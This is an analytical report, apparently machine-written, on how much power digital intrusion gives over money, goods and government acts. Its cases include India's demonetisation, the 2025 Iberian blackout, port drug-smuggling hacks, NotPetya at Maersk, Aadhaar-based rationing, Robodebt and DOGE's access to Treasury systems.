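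The International Labour Organization defines informal employment as jobs that, in law or in practice, fall outside labour regulation, income tax or social protection. It estimates from household and labour force surveys that about 58 percent of the world's workers, or more than two billion people, have such jobs. Many of them have no employer with a payroll system that a government or an intruder could alter to change their pay.

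The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, estimated that about 6 billion people were online in 2025 and about 2.2 billion were offline. It counts people as online if they have used the internet from any place and on any device in the past three months, so someone who went online once on a borrowed phone counts the same as an office worker who is online all day. The agency estimates the figure for countries that have no recent survey.

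These groups overlap, so their counts can't be added together. A street vendor who sells vegetables may work informally and still receive most of her income through UPI. A farmer in Kenya can send mobile money from a basic phone that has never connected to the internet. Findex covers only people aged 15 and over, while the count of people offline includes young children.

People who are offline can still depend on networks. An Indian family may get its subsidised grain from a shop that checks a fingerprint against Aadhaar, the national biometric identity database. If the check fails, the family may go without, even if no one in it has ever used a web browser. Some people who are online do have alternatives, and go back to cash and talking in person when a government shuts down the internet. Two sudden shocks give better evidence about whether people can switch than any count of users.

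### India withdraws its banknotes

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86 percent of the currency by value. People could deposit the old notes in a bank until the end of the year, but the authorities had printed far too few new ones to replace them, and banks limited withdrawals for weeks.

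Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Cash and the Economy*, estimated the damage by comparing districts with a severe shortage of new notes to districts with a milder one. The central bank distributed the notes through vaults at bank branches, and some districts received far fewer than others relative to what they had lost. The economists argue that these differences had little to do with how local economies were already doing, which makes the comparison valid.

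Official output statistics capture sudden changes in informal work poorly, so the economists used employment surveys and satellite measurements of light at night. In the districts with the worst shortages, activity fell further, bank lending grew more slowly, and people took up electronic payments faster. Adding up the effects across the country, the economists estimated that the policy reduced output and employment by about 2 percentage points in the last quarter of 2016. The loss faded over the next few months.

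The national figure requires more assumptions than the comparison between districts. The comparison cannot detect harm that every district suffered equally, such as a general loss of confidence. It can also be inaccurate if a shortage in one district reduced sales in its neighbours. The evidence that a cash shortage damages an economy is strong, but the size of the damage to India as a whole is less certain.

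A loss of 2 percentage points in a quarter is serious, but small compared with the loss of 86 percent of the currency. During the shortage, shopkeepers could give credit to customers they knew, some traders kept accepting the old notes, and people with bank accounts and phones could pay electronically. A population that depends heavily on one way of paying can still improvise when it disappears, at least for a few weeks and when people expect it to return.

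The episode also shows why cash is hard to attack through a network but still within a government's reach. An intruder in the central bank's computers could not have made the notes in people's pockets worthless, but Modi could do it with a speech because banks, courts and shopkeepers recognised his government's authority to decide what counted as money. That authority had limits, since the government had hoped that people with illegal hoards would be unable to deposit them, but the central bank later reported that about 99 percent of the withdrawn notes had come back. By 2025 the value of notes in circulation was about double its level before the announcement, despite the growth of UPI.

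### The power fails in Spain and Portugal

The opposite shock came on 28 April 2025, when the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed shortly after 12:30 p.m. Many card terminals, cash machines and mobile phone masts stopped working. Shops that stayed open often took only cash, and people without any had trouble buying food, water or a ride home. Most customers had power again by the next morning.

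CaixaBank Research, the economics department of a large Spanish bank, estimated from the bank's own payment data that spending fell by more than a third on the day of the blackout. That figure includes purchases made before the power went out, so the drop during the outage was steeper. Some of the missing purchases were probably only postponed.

Card records can show when card spending stopped, but not how much cash replaced it. Shops do not need to report cash sales to a bank, and people who already had notes in their wallets left no record when they spent them. Reports of cash-only shops and queues at the few working cash machines show that cash was useful, but they do not measure the share of normal trade it supported.

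The blackout also did not isolate the effect of losing electronic payments. Lights, trains, lifts and refrigerators failed too, and some shops would have closed even if every customer had carried cash. An attack that stopped only the payment systems would leave shops lit and staff at work, so cash might be more useful than it was that day. But such an attack could also last longer than a night, and by then many people would have spent their cash.

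The blackout also disrupted cash payments. Cash machines need electricity and a connection to the bank to dispense money, and many tills need power to open or look up prices. Notes that people already held remained usable, which is why emergency planning now includes advice to households about keeping cash.

### Keeping cash as a reserve

Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland now suggest keeping roughly €70 to €100 in cash per household member, enough for about three days of essentials (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, *Keep calm and carry cash*, European Central Bank, 2025). Cash at home is much harder for an attacker to reach than a bank balance, though a household that can barely pay its rent may struggle to set aside even that much.

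Cash held in reserve is of little use if no one will accept it. Norway strengthened consumers' right to pay in cash in October 2024, and Hungary added such a right to its constitution in 2025. In the United States, Massachusetts has required shops to accept cash for in-person purchases since 1978, and Greene notes in the Atlanta Fed's podcast that some cities and towns elsewhere passed similar laws about 30 years later. Businesses in the rest of the country can refuse cash.

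Access to cash matters as much as its acceptance. Since September 2024, Britain's financial regulator has required the largest banks and building societies to assess gaps in local cash services and fill significant ones. The European Central Bank and the euro area's national central banks have a strategy to keep cash widely available and accepted, and they surveyed companies about cash in 2021, 2024 and 2026.

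These measures cost money even when few people pay in cash, because the vaults, lorries and sorting machines must be in place before an emergency. O'Brien and Phelps argue that America still needs a robust cash infrastructure to keep its payment system resilient, and more than 90 percent of the consumers they surveyed had no plans to stop using cash. Yet the number of cash payments has fallen by more than half since 2016, so shops and banks have less reason to pay for handling cash.

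In 2024 the Federal Reserve began testing new machines for sorting and checking banknotes in four of its cash offices, to replace machines that are more than 30 years old. It is also replacing its New Jersey centre, which processes more currency than any of its other sites.

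## Surveys and case reports on software in ports, shipping and supply chains

Moving cash to shops takes vaults and lorries, and moving goods also takes ships, cranes and warehouses. Software coordinates most of this equipment. Some programs only pass messages between firms, while others send instructions that a machine or driver carries out within minutes. An intruder's power over goods therefore depends on which program they get into.

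### From an order to a collected container

Suppose a Dutch chain of garden shops buys chairs from a factory in Vietnam. The chain records its orders, stock and payments in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. When chairs run low, the system drafts a purchase order. After a buyer at the chain approves it, the system sends it to the factory by electronic data interchange (EDI). EDI messages have a standard format, with fixed places for the quantity, price and delivery date, so the factory's software can read the order without anyone retyping it.

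An EDI message, much like a SWIFT message, is a request that has an effect only if the receiving firm honours it. An ERP system can do more, such as sending a warehouse an order to ship stock or queuing a supplier's invoice for payment.

The factory packs the chairs into a container and hands it to a shipping line. At each port, a terminal operating system records where every container is and decides which one to move next. The system usually shows the instruction on a crane driver's screen, but at an automated terminal it can send the instruction straight to the crane. Carriers, terminals, hauliers and customs also share a platform called a port community system, such as Rotterdam's Portbase. This platform can give a haulier the right to collect a container but can't physically move it.

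| Stage | Record that counts | Who relies on it | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Purchase order in both firms' ERP systems | The factory | A buyer who does not recognise the order |
| Voyage | Bill of lading | The shipping line, the buyer and any bank lending against the goods | Another person with a claim to the goods |
| Border | Customs declaration | Customs officers | A scan, a weighing or an open door |
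| Yard | Terminal operating system | Crane drivers or automatic cranes | An empty slot where the container should be |
| Gate | Release and pick-up right in the port community system | The terminal | The usual haulier, arriving to find the container gone |
| Warehouse | Receipt in the chain's ERP system | The accounts department | A worker who counts too few chairs |

Before the chain pays, its ERP system typically compares the order, the warehouse receipt and the invoice. An intruder who changed one of these records would probably cause a mismatch that someone would have to investigate. To steal the chairs, she would need to fool the terminal and a haulier, and remove the container before the real haulier arrived.

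### Why the bill of lading stayed on paper

Shipping lines issue about 45 million bills of lading a year, according to FreshPlaza's *DCSA's member carriers commit to a fully standardised electronic bill of lading*. A bill of lading is the shipping line's receipt for the goods, a record of the terms of carriage and a document of title, which means that whoever properly holds the original can claim the goods. A trader can therefore sell a cargo while it is at sea by handing over the paper, and a bank that lends against the cargo can keep the paper until the borrower repays.

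A computer file makes a poor bill of lading because anyone can make a copy that is as good as the original. An electronic bill therefore needs a platform that records only one holder at a time, and a legal system that treats that holder like the holder of a paper bill. English law, which governs many shipping contracts, did not do so until 2023.

The Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA) is a standards body whose nine members are large shipping lines. Its figures show that 1.2 percent of bills of lading were electronic in 2021 and nearly 5 percent in the first half of 2024, according to Global Trade Review's *eBL adoption doubles to 5% but barriers to digitisation remain, DCSA finds*. The share reached 11 percent by mid-2025, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Shipping industry pushes toward electronic bills of lading*. A vendor's blog post from April 2026,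 Identigate's *Why Electronic Bill of Lading Adoption Is Stuck at 11%*, still gave that figure in its title.

The platforms for electronic bills of lading caused part of the delay. Until recently, the exporter, importer, shipping line and bank all had to join the same platform. DCSA's *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust* (2026) explains that there were more than a dozen platforms, and no bank could join them all. In June 2026, five platforms adopted common rules that let users transfer a bill from one platform to another. DCSA says the rules also work in countries whose law does not yet recognise electronic bills.

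Technology is not the only obstacle, as nearly a third of the companies and other parties involved say they are waiting for others to adopt electronic bills of lading first, according to DCSA. The nine shipping lines have promised to issue every bill electronically by 2030, but DCSA (2025) told a committee that advises the American shipping regulator that cargo owners had made no similar promise as a group. A lack of knowledge does not seem to explain firms' caution. In a 2024 survey that HKUST Li & Fung Supply Chain Institute's *Accelerating Electronic Bill of Lading Adoption* (2026) analyses, 40 percent of the firms that knew "a great deal" about electronic bills used only paper, compared with 33 percent of those that knew "some".

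A network intruder cannot reach an original paper bill of lading in a bank's safe, any more than a banknote. If the bill is electronic, someone who can alter the platform's register might be able to change who is entitled to the cargo. Criminals have long forged paper bills, however. The 11 percent figure understates how many containers travel without paper, because many go under a sea waybill, which names the receiver and which nobody has to present.

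### What the surveys count

In the same 2024 survey, about half of the firms used electronic bills, at a time when only about 5 percent of bills were electronic. These figures are compatible because a firm counts as a user even if it issues very few electronic bills. If all firms were the same size and half of them used electronic bills for a tenth of their shipments, 5 percent of bills would be electronic. Most of the growth has been among firms that use both kinds, whose share rose from 28.0 percent in 2022 to 41.7 percent in 2024, according to AJOT's *FIT Alliance's 2024 eBL survey shows steady rise*. A count of adopters does not show that these firms still know how to work with paper.

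Surveys of governments have a similar problem. For *Digital and Sustainable Trade Facilitation* (2025), the United Nations asked experts in 174 countries which trade procedures their governments had put online, checked the answers and let the governments review them. It found that 99 percent of the countries have an automated customs system and 96 percent accept electronic customs declarations. The average score is 71 percent for paperless trade within a country, but 49 percent for exchanging documents electronically between countries.

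These scores give a country three points for each measure it has fully implemented, two for partial implementation, one for a pilot and none otherwise, so they do not measure the share of trade that is paperless. If every country had partly implemented every measure, the world would score 67 percent, close to the actual 71. Eighty percent of countries have introduced a single window, which lets a trader file documents for several border agencies in one place, but only 31 percent have fully implemented it.

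Since 1 January 2024, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has required its member states to operate a maritime single window, through which ships report their arrival, stay and departure. Identigate reports that a committee of the organisation approved further amendments on cybersecurity in April 2026, to take effect in 2029. The single-window rule requires governments to accept data electronically, but a port can comply without automating its cranes.

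Most container terminals still rely on people to drive the cranes. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, counted 53 automated container terminals and estimated that they had about 4 percent of world capacity. China has opened more since, so the share is probably higher now. Most of the 53 were only partly automated, with driverless cranes in the storage yard and people working elsewhere. At terminals without automation, an intruder in the terminal's operating system can show crane drivers false instructions but cannot operate the cranes.

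### Traffickers in the ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam

A trafficker who hides cocaine in another company's container needs permission to collect that container from the port. According to the trade magazine Computable, three Belgian IT workers helped a gang get this permission in Antwerp in 2012 and 2013. They broke into the networks of nearly all the port's large shipping lines and terminals and stole the PIN codes that drivers used to collect containers. Computable reported from the trial that the gang collected 16 containers intended for other companies, each holding 100 or 200 kilograms of cocaine.

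The thefts were only partly remote. Members of the group also planted devices inside company offices, and drivers had to fetch the containers. The shipping line MSC noticed its network behaving strangely and hired a private detective, who found the devices. The three IT workers, who said the gang had threatened them and their families, received prison sentences of three to eight years, and members of the gang received up to 15 years.

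OCCRP's *Inside Job*, which draws on court records, describes a Dutch hacker who was selling a similar service to traffickers in 2020. For €500,000 he would choose a company whose containers customs rarely scanned, cancel the real haulier's collection and forge a transport order for the traffickers' own driver. Police intercepted both shipments for which he was convicted. In Costa Rica, officers found 3.8 tonnes of cocaine because the container's weight did not match its declared weight. The paperwork was in order, but the scales were not connected to any system he could reach. Dutch authorities found the other shipment in Rotterdam, where 210 kilograms had been packed among bottles of wine.

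He then broke into the network of a terminal in Antwerp with the help of an office clerk, who had been offered €10,000 to plug in a USB stick. He was active in that network for seven months and boasted of "total control", but the court noted no evidence that he took part in any trafficking attempt after the break-in. A Dutch court sentenced him to ten years in 2022. In January 2026 an appeal court cut this to seven, partly because the appeal had taken so long, and he has appealed again, according to The Record's *Dutch court sentences hacker who used port systems to smuggle cocaine*. A Belgian court convicted the clerk.

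Court cases are a biased sample because they include only people who got caught. European police believe that PIN code fraud has helped traffickers move at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Rotterdam and Antwerp since 2018. Some drivers unload the drugs and then deliver the container to its rightful owner, who never learns about the smuggling. The traffickers can keep their gain because no one knows to recover it.

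Software has reduced the number of accomplices that traffickers need. They once had to corrupt a chain of people from crane operators to customs inspectors, but experts told OCCRP that one corrupt employee and a driver may now be enough. Criminals often get container release codes from people rather than by hacking, and the head of Rotterdam's seaport police said that corruption is the most common source of this kind of information. OCCRP reports that in some cases up to 10,000 people in a single shipping company could see the codes. Criminals paid between €20,000 and €300,000 for a code, which suggests that access was hard to get even with so many potential sellers. Rotterdam has since replaced the codes with a system called Secure Chain.

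### Stealing a load by pretending to be a carrier

Thieves in North America can steal freight by taking over a real carrier's email account and accepting jobs in its name. Companies often ship freight through brokers, who may hire carriers they have never met. Once a thief has accepted a job, he can send his own lorry, or hire an honest driver and give the driver a false address.

CargoNet, a theft-tracking business owned by the data company Verisk, estimates that thieves took about $725 million of cargo in the United States and Canada in 2025, according to Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025*. Losses rose 60 percent from the year before because thieves chose more valuable loads; the number of incidents barely changed. In the first quarter of 2026, CargoNet recorded 767 incidents and losses of $131.58 million, according to Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as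 Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026). Food Logistics reports that in the second quarter incidents fell to 677 while losses rose sharply, and that compromised business email was the main entry point for the more sophisticated schemes.

These totals cover every kind of cargo theft, including thieves who drive away with a parked trailer. Such "straight" theft still caused most losses in late 2025, according to FleetOwner's *Holiday-season cargo theft surges as thieves expand tactics and target high-demand freight* (2025). Impersonation therefore probably accounted for less than half of the $725 million, although some victims never report a theft.

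American lorries carry well over $10 trillion of goods a year, so even the full $725 million is less than 0.01 percent of that. Sending a false email costs a thief almost nothing, but for every stolen load the thief needs a lorry, a driver, a place to unload and a buyer, and each of these can expose the theft and the person behind it. In 2026, Manhattan prosecutors charged members of an alleged ring that had impersonated carriers in several states, according to Verisk.

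CargoNet expects thieves to keep targeting memory modules, storage drives and business computers. Unlike stolen bank balances, these items cannot be frozen from a distance, so once the thieves have emptied the lorry, the police have to find the goods.

### NotPetya at Maersk

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through the networks of companies around the world. It arrived in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and made the computers it reached unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military, whose target was Ukraine.

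Maersk, then the world's largest container line, used the accounting program at an office in Ukraine. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, the malware disabled 17 of the company's 76 terminals. The computers on its ships still worked and could send EDI files listing their cargo, but the terminals had lost the software that read them. Lorries queued outside closed gates because no one inside could tell which container was whose.

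While Maersk rebuilt its systems, staff took bookings through private email and messaging accounts and kept records in spreadsheets and on paper. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that volumes had fallen by only 20 percent during that period. That figure is an average that includes terminals where almost nothing moved for days, and no outsider appears to have checked it. Maersk put its loss at $250 million to $300 million.

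Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It had backups of many individual servers but none of its domain controllers, the computers that record who may log in and what they may use. NotPetya had wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived. The Ghana office's connection was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it to England by plane. The company recovered partly through luck and partly because it could bring hundreds of people to one building and buy many new computers within days.

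The attackers caused enormous disruption but gained no control over Maersk's shipping. They could not have sent even one container to an address they chose, because the malware destroyed the systems they would have needed.

### Factories and breweries in 2025

Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its computer systems after an intrusion at the end of August 2025. Its British factories made no cars for about five weeks. Their robots still worked, but without its software the company could not track the thousands of parts that go into each car, which arrive shortly before workers fit them. It also struggled to pay its suppliers. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company to protect its supply chain.

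The Office for National Statistics first estimated that British motor manufacturing fell by 28.6 percent in September, enough to take 0.17 percentage points off that month's economic output. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit set up by the insurance industry, put the total cost to Britain at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. The second figure comes from a model and depends on how much of the lost production the company later makes up. Jaguar Land Rover reported £196 million in direct costs for the quarter, so the lost production and the harm to others were much larger than the cost of repairing computers.

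A month later, ransomware halted orders and shipments at Asahi, the Japanese brewer. Its breweries restarted within days but could not ship beer as usual while the ordering system was down. Employees took orders by telephone, fax and hand. In November, Asahi said it expected deliveries to return to normal by February 2026.

Working on paper was more practical for Asahi than it could have been for Jaguar Land Rover, because a clerk can write down an order for 50 crates but cannot keep a car plant supplied by hand. The cost of a stoppage depends on how complicated the work is as well as how much of it the firm has computerised. The intruders obtained no beer or cars from either attack. Criminals can demand money to end such a stoppage, as ransomware gangs do with hospitals and governments, but they lose leverage as the victim rebuilds its systems.

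### When people refuse to move the goods

A strike can hold up a container that has a valid booking, a paid invoice and customs clearance. In October 2024 a strike by about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, although the computers kept working. A year later, a strike by lashers, the workers who fasten and unfasten containers on ships, stopped most container handling at Rotterdam for several days. Rotterdam has some of the most automated terminals in the world, but their cranes cannot lift a container until it is unfastened from the ship.

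Customs officers can also stop a container whose papers are in order, for example because export controls forbid its contents. But European ports handled about 98 million containers in 2021, and officers inspected only an estimated 2 percent of them, according to OCCRP. At that rate, if a smuggler sent a hundred containers and officers chose which to inspect independently and at random, the chance that they inspected none of his would be about 13 percent (0.98¹⁰⁰).

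People can refuse an order only if they know that something is wrong. The strikers knew what they were refusing, but a driver with a forged transport order does not know it is forged, so an intruder can use the driver to divert one container, or 16. If she tried to divert much of a port's traffic, hundreds of hauliers would arrive to find their containers missing, and the terminal would have a strong reason to stop releasing any.

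## Service counts and field experiments on digital government

Customs clearance is one of many official acts that people now apply for online. Estonia has moved more of them online than almost any other country. A January 2025 press release, *Estonia Becomes a Fully Digital Nation* (2025), reported that the share of government services online reached 99 percent after couples could apply online to marry, and 100 percent after they could apply to divorce.

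To divorce in Estonia, however, one partner fills in an online form, then the other does, and after a 30-day wait the couple must see an official once in person, according to eesti.ca, an Estonian-Canadian news site. The 100 percent therefore includes services that people can start but cannot finish online.

### How Estonia runs its services

An Estonian identity card has a chip with two secret keys, each protected by its own PIN. One key proves who is logging in, and the other signs documents. Estonian law has treated a digital signature like a handwritten one since 2000, so a signed file can be a binding contract.

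Government databases exchange information through X-Road. When a parent applies for a benefit, the benefits office can get the child's birth record from the population register instead of asking the parent for a certificate. Each agency keeps its own database and decides which data other agencies may request, and the agencies' servers sign and log the messages. Someone who took over one agency's server could change that agency's records and request any data the agency was allowed to request, but could not rewrite the other registers. The dollar system is similar in that each bank keeps its own ledger.

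The identity card is a weak point shared by all the services that rely on it. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian cards that could have let an attacker work out a card's secret key. The government blocked the affected cards until their holders updated them, which many did from home. No one is known to have exploited the flaw.

Estonians can also vote online, and just over half of those who voted in the 2023 parliamentary election did so. The voter's computer encrypts the ballot, which the voter then signs with an ID card. Officials remove the signatures before they decrypt the votes. People can vote again if someone pressured them, and a paper vote replaces an online one. Security researchers argued in 2014 that a foreign state could alter votes without anyone noticing, and Estonia has since added more ways to check the count. An attacker who altered votes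 undetected could only change who won, and those winners would take office because everyone else believed the result.

Some legal procedures in Estonia still require human involvement. Couples can apply online to marry but must attend a ceremony. Chu describes marriage there as "one appointment easier" in *Estonians trust their government. That's why it can offer advanced services*. House sales require a notary, who can meet the buyer and seller by video.

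### What e-government indices count

The United Nations ranks 193 countries on a scale from 0 to 1. United Nations' *2024 E-Government Development Index* put Denmark first with 0.9847 and Estonia second with 0.9727. The score is the average of three others, which United Nations' *Denmark, Estonia and Singapore top the 2024 UN E-government ranking* (2024) lists as online services, telecommunications and human capacity:

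index = (online services + telecommunications + human capacity) ÷ 3

The human capacity part of the score mostly measures literacy and schooling. A country that raised it from 0.6 to 0.9 would gain 0.1 on the index without putting any new services online.

The European Union's eGovernment Benchmark tests the services themselves more directly. Its testers try tasks such as registering a birth or starting a company, and record how much they can do online. In the 2024 edition Estonia scored 92 out of 100, against an EU average of 76. The European Commission also tracks each country's progress towards the EU's digital targets for 2030, and its 2025 report found Estonia on course for all eight of the targets it analysed. The report adds that Estonia has arranged to keep governing digitally from outside its borders in a disaster. Estonia keeps copies of important registers in a data centre in Luxembourg.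 If a foreign army occupied the country, those copies could still show who owned each house, but they could not stop the army from evicting the owners.

The latest digital government index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, measures government policy in 42 countries. It ranks South Korea first, Australia second, Estonia sixth and Denmark eighth, according to Global Government Forum's *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government* (2026). South Korea came first even though a fire at one data centre had stopped hundreds of its government systems in September 2025.

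About 62 percent of Germans use digital public services, compared with more than 90 percent of Estonians, according to a report described by the German broadcaster DW. Usage rates and rankings such as the UN index don't show how many decisions software can make without human sign-off, or what happens to people it refuses. In India, software can determine whether a poor family gets food, yet the country ranked 97th on the UN index in 2024.

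### Food rations in Jharkhand

India's Aadhaar database gives each of more than 1.3 billion people a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. Many government payments now go straight to the bank account linked to that number. In 2017 the phone company Airtel opened accounts at its own payments bank for millions of customers who were verifying their phone numbers, and their cooking-gas subsidies began to arrive there. Many had not knowingly agreed to this. Redirecting the money took only one changed entry per person. The identity authority suspended Airtel's right to run Aadhaar checks, and the company, which had a licence and a business to protect, agreed to return about 1.9 billion rupees.

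Rations depend on a fingerprint as well as an account number. The Indian government sends grain to licensed dealers, who sell it at subsidised prices to households with a ration card. Some of the grain never reaches those households, a loss economists call leakage. Jharkhand, a poor state in the east, tried to reduce leakage by having dealers check customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar before each sale.

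*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on identity checks in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. The state introduced the checks in 87 randomly chosen administrative blocks first and in 45 others later. The economists compared how much grain the government sent out with how much households in each group said they received.

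The fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage. A dealer could take a customer's fingerprint, record a full sale and hand over less grain. Collecting rations became slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the experiment, about a quarter of the total, received 10 percent less on average.

In July 2017 the state began using data from the machines to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and sent correspondingly less. Leakage fell sharply, but households also received less, partly because some dealers no longer had the grain that the records showed. The state dropped the policy within months. The policy began in all areas at about the same time, so the evidence on its effects is weaker than that from the randomised stage. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million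 legitimate beneficiaries lost access to rations at some point during the reforms.

The state had also been cancelling ration cards that it said belonged to "ghost" households. The Wire reports that in a sample survey by the same economists, close to 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to real households. Such claims were hard to check because the data was hard to get. Jharkhand said it had removed close to 300,000 names from its pension lists but refused to publish them, according to The Wire's *In Jharkhand's Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable*.

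In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and his colleagues call the economists' summary of their own findings misleading. In their view, the fingerprint checks brought "pain without gain", and the few months in which leakage fell do not change that. The two sides disagree more about emphasis than about the experiment's main result, since both accept that the checks alone did not reduce leakage.

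Biometric checks do not inevitably exclude people. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar also studied biometric smartcards that the state of Andhra Pradesh used to pay pensions and public-works wages. In that experiment, workers got their money faster, leakage in the wage programme fell by about two-fifths, and there was no sign that the cards shut people out. Officials there could still pay people who had no card, whereas a household in Jharkhand whose biometric check failed had far fewer alternatives.

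An intruder who could make fingerprint checks fail across a state would cause hunger within weeks, but would not get the grain. How long the harm lasted would depend on how soon the government told dealers to ignore the machines. Families could do little, because dealers would need a record of each sale to account for their stock.

### Who decides when software decides

A caseworker in a welfare office has discretion, the freedom to choose within the rules. She can accept a late form or believe an unusual story. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers move this discretion to the people who turn the law into code, whose choices affect every case at once. At first, officials still decide cases, using a screen that guides and records what they do. Later, the software decides the cases, and officials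 handle only complaints and exceptions. Bovens and Zouridis drew their examples from Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, fits the theory well. It compared the income people had reported with their tax records to find those who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. The software spread that total evenly across the fortnights unless the person supplied payslips, which could be several years old.

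Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight

The claimant had reported everything correctly, but the calculation showed her earning A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. The software then issued a debt. Before the scheme, officials investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year, often by contacting employers. At its height, the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week.

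The state could collect many of the debts without sending anyone to people's homes. It deducted money from later benefits or kept tax refunds. It took a refund of about A$1,700 from Deanna Amato, a local government employee, before she knew about her supposed debt.

Members of an appeals tribunal ruled from 2017 onwards that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal to a court, and it kept using the method for other people. In November 2019, after Amato sued, the government conceded that her debt had no legal basis, and the Federal Court declared the same. In 2020 the government promised refunds. The federal judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully raised at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of that. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public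 inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The front-line staff had lost much of their discretion, as the theory predicts, but programmers had not gained it. Senior officials chose averaging after government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might need a change in the law. The tribunal could still decide individual cases correctly but could not stop more letters from going out. One scandal cannot show how often automation has this result, because royal commissions do not investigate programmes that work.

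Robodebt also shows how long a false database entry can last when a government defends it. People paid because the letters really came from the state, and stopping the method took more than four years and a court case. If an intruder inserted the same debts, no ministers or lawyers would defend them, and the department would probably cancel them once it found the intrusion.

### Inside the US Treasury's payment systems

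In 2025 two newcomers gained access, with a president's support, to some of the world's most important government payment systems. The US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion that fiscal year, more than 88 percent of all federal payments, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026).

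Agencies, rather than the bureau, decide whom to pay. At most agencies, one employee enters a batch of payments and a second certifies that they are legal and correct. The bureau's software then checks the batch and passes it to the Federal Reserve. In two months, the software let through more than 560,000 payments, worth about $23 billion, with clearly invalid taxpayer numbers, such as the same digit nine times. In another system, an agency submitted six batches twice and paid out nearly $300,000 too much, which it recovered after 38 days. The auditors found no evidence of fraud, but someone who could forge both the entry and the certification might well get a false payment through.

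On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and ordered agencies to give it full access to their unclassified systems. The Treasury appointed two DOGE employees, the software executive Thomas Krause and the engineer Marko Elez. Krause had no account and could only ask staff to show him a system. Elez could view, copy and print data in three systems and read the source code of three, according to *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, the GAO.

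Staff also mistakenly gave Elez the power to change data in one system. Both audits found that staff corrected this the next day, 1 February, before he had opened the system. Before either audit was written, Judge Vargas (2025) wrote in *Opinion and Order* that staff discovered the mistake only after Elez had used the system under supervision on 5 February. The auditors' version is probably more reliable, because GAO examined the system's logs, while the judge had to rely on sworn statements.

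Officials granted all of this access, so no hacking was required. The Treasury secretary approved the plan, the department gave Elez an interim security clearance, and the bureau gave him a laptop, his only way into the systems. According to press reports at the time, David Lebryk, the senior career official in charge of payments, left after a dispute over access. Krause later took over his duties. Elez could not have obtained the laptop from abroad by skill alone, though a thief might have stolen the login of someone who already had one.

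Elez and the bureau's staff set up a process to copy payment files that might break the president's order on foreign aid and send them to the State Department. They sent four files on 7 February, and the Treasury paid them the same day after the State Department cleared them. On 10 February the State Department asked the bureau to hold another file. The process did not interrupt any payments by USAID, the main foreign aid agency, because the State Department had decided to review that agency's files before they reached the Treasury. The administration could stop aid by telling officials what to certify, so it had little need to intercept payments later.

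Elez resigned after 16 days, and a court restricted DOGE's access two days later, so the episode shows little about what the team could have done with more time. The controls were weak, however. GAO found that the bureau had fully implemented only five of 14 selected safeguards and that Elez had emailed unencrypted payment information to another agency.

Nineteen states sued, and on 21 February 2025 Vargas barred DOGE staff from records containing personal or confidential financial information, but she refused to stop them from developing ways to halt payments. She allowed one new employee access on 11 April and three more on 27 May, after the Treasury had vetted and trained them, according to the New York Attorney General's *Brief for State Appellees* (2026). The brief, which gives the states' side, argues that the government's appeal no longer matters because DOGE has disbanded.

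A judge in Washington ruled differently in a case brought by unions and an advocacy group. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Can Keep Access to Treasury Payment Systems, Court Says* reports that she refused an injunction in March 2025 because they had not shown that anyone was likely to leak their members' data. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026) reports that she ruled for the government a year later because the plaintiffs had not challenged a "final agency action". Court orders worked in New York because Treasury officials obeyed them, but to stop an anonymous intruder the bureau would have had to find the account and close it.

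### Acts that need people to obey

A database entry can complete some official acts and only begin others.

| Official act | What a database entry can do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit payment | Send, stop or redirect the money | Little, unless someone complains |
| Tax assessment | Create a debt and keep a refund | Seizing goods from someone who will not pay |
| Driving licence | Grant or cancel it | Stopping someone who drives without one |
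| Eviction | List the hearing and issue the papers | A judge in a contested case, then bailiffs |
| Arrest | Show that a person is wanted | Officers to find and hold the person |
| Conscription | Serve the call-up and penalise those who ignore it | Recruits who report, or police who fetch them |
| Command of troops | Transmit an order | Officers and soldiers who carry it out |

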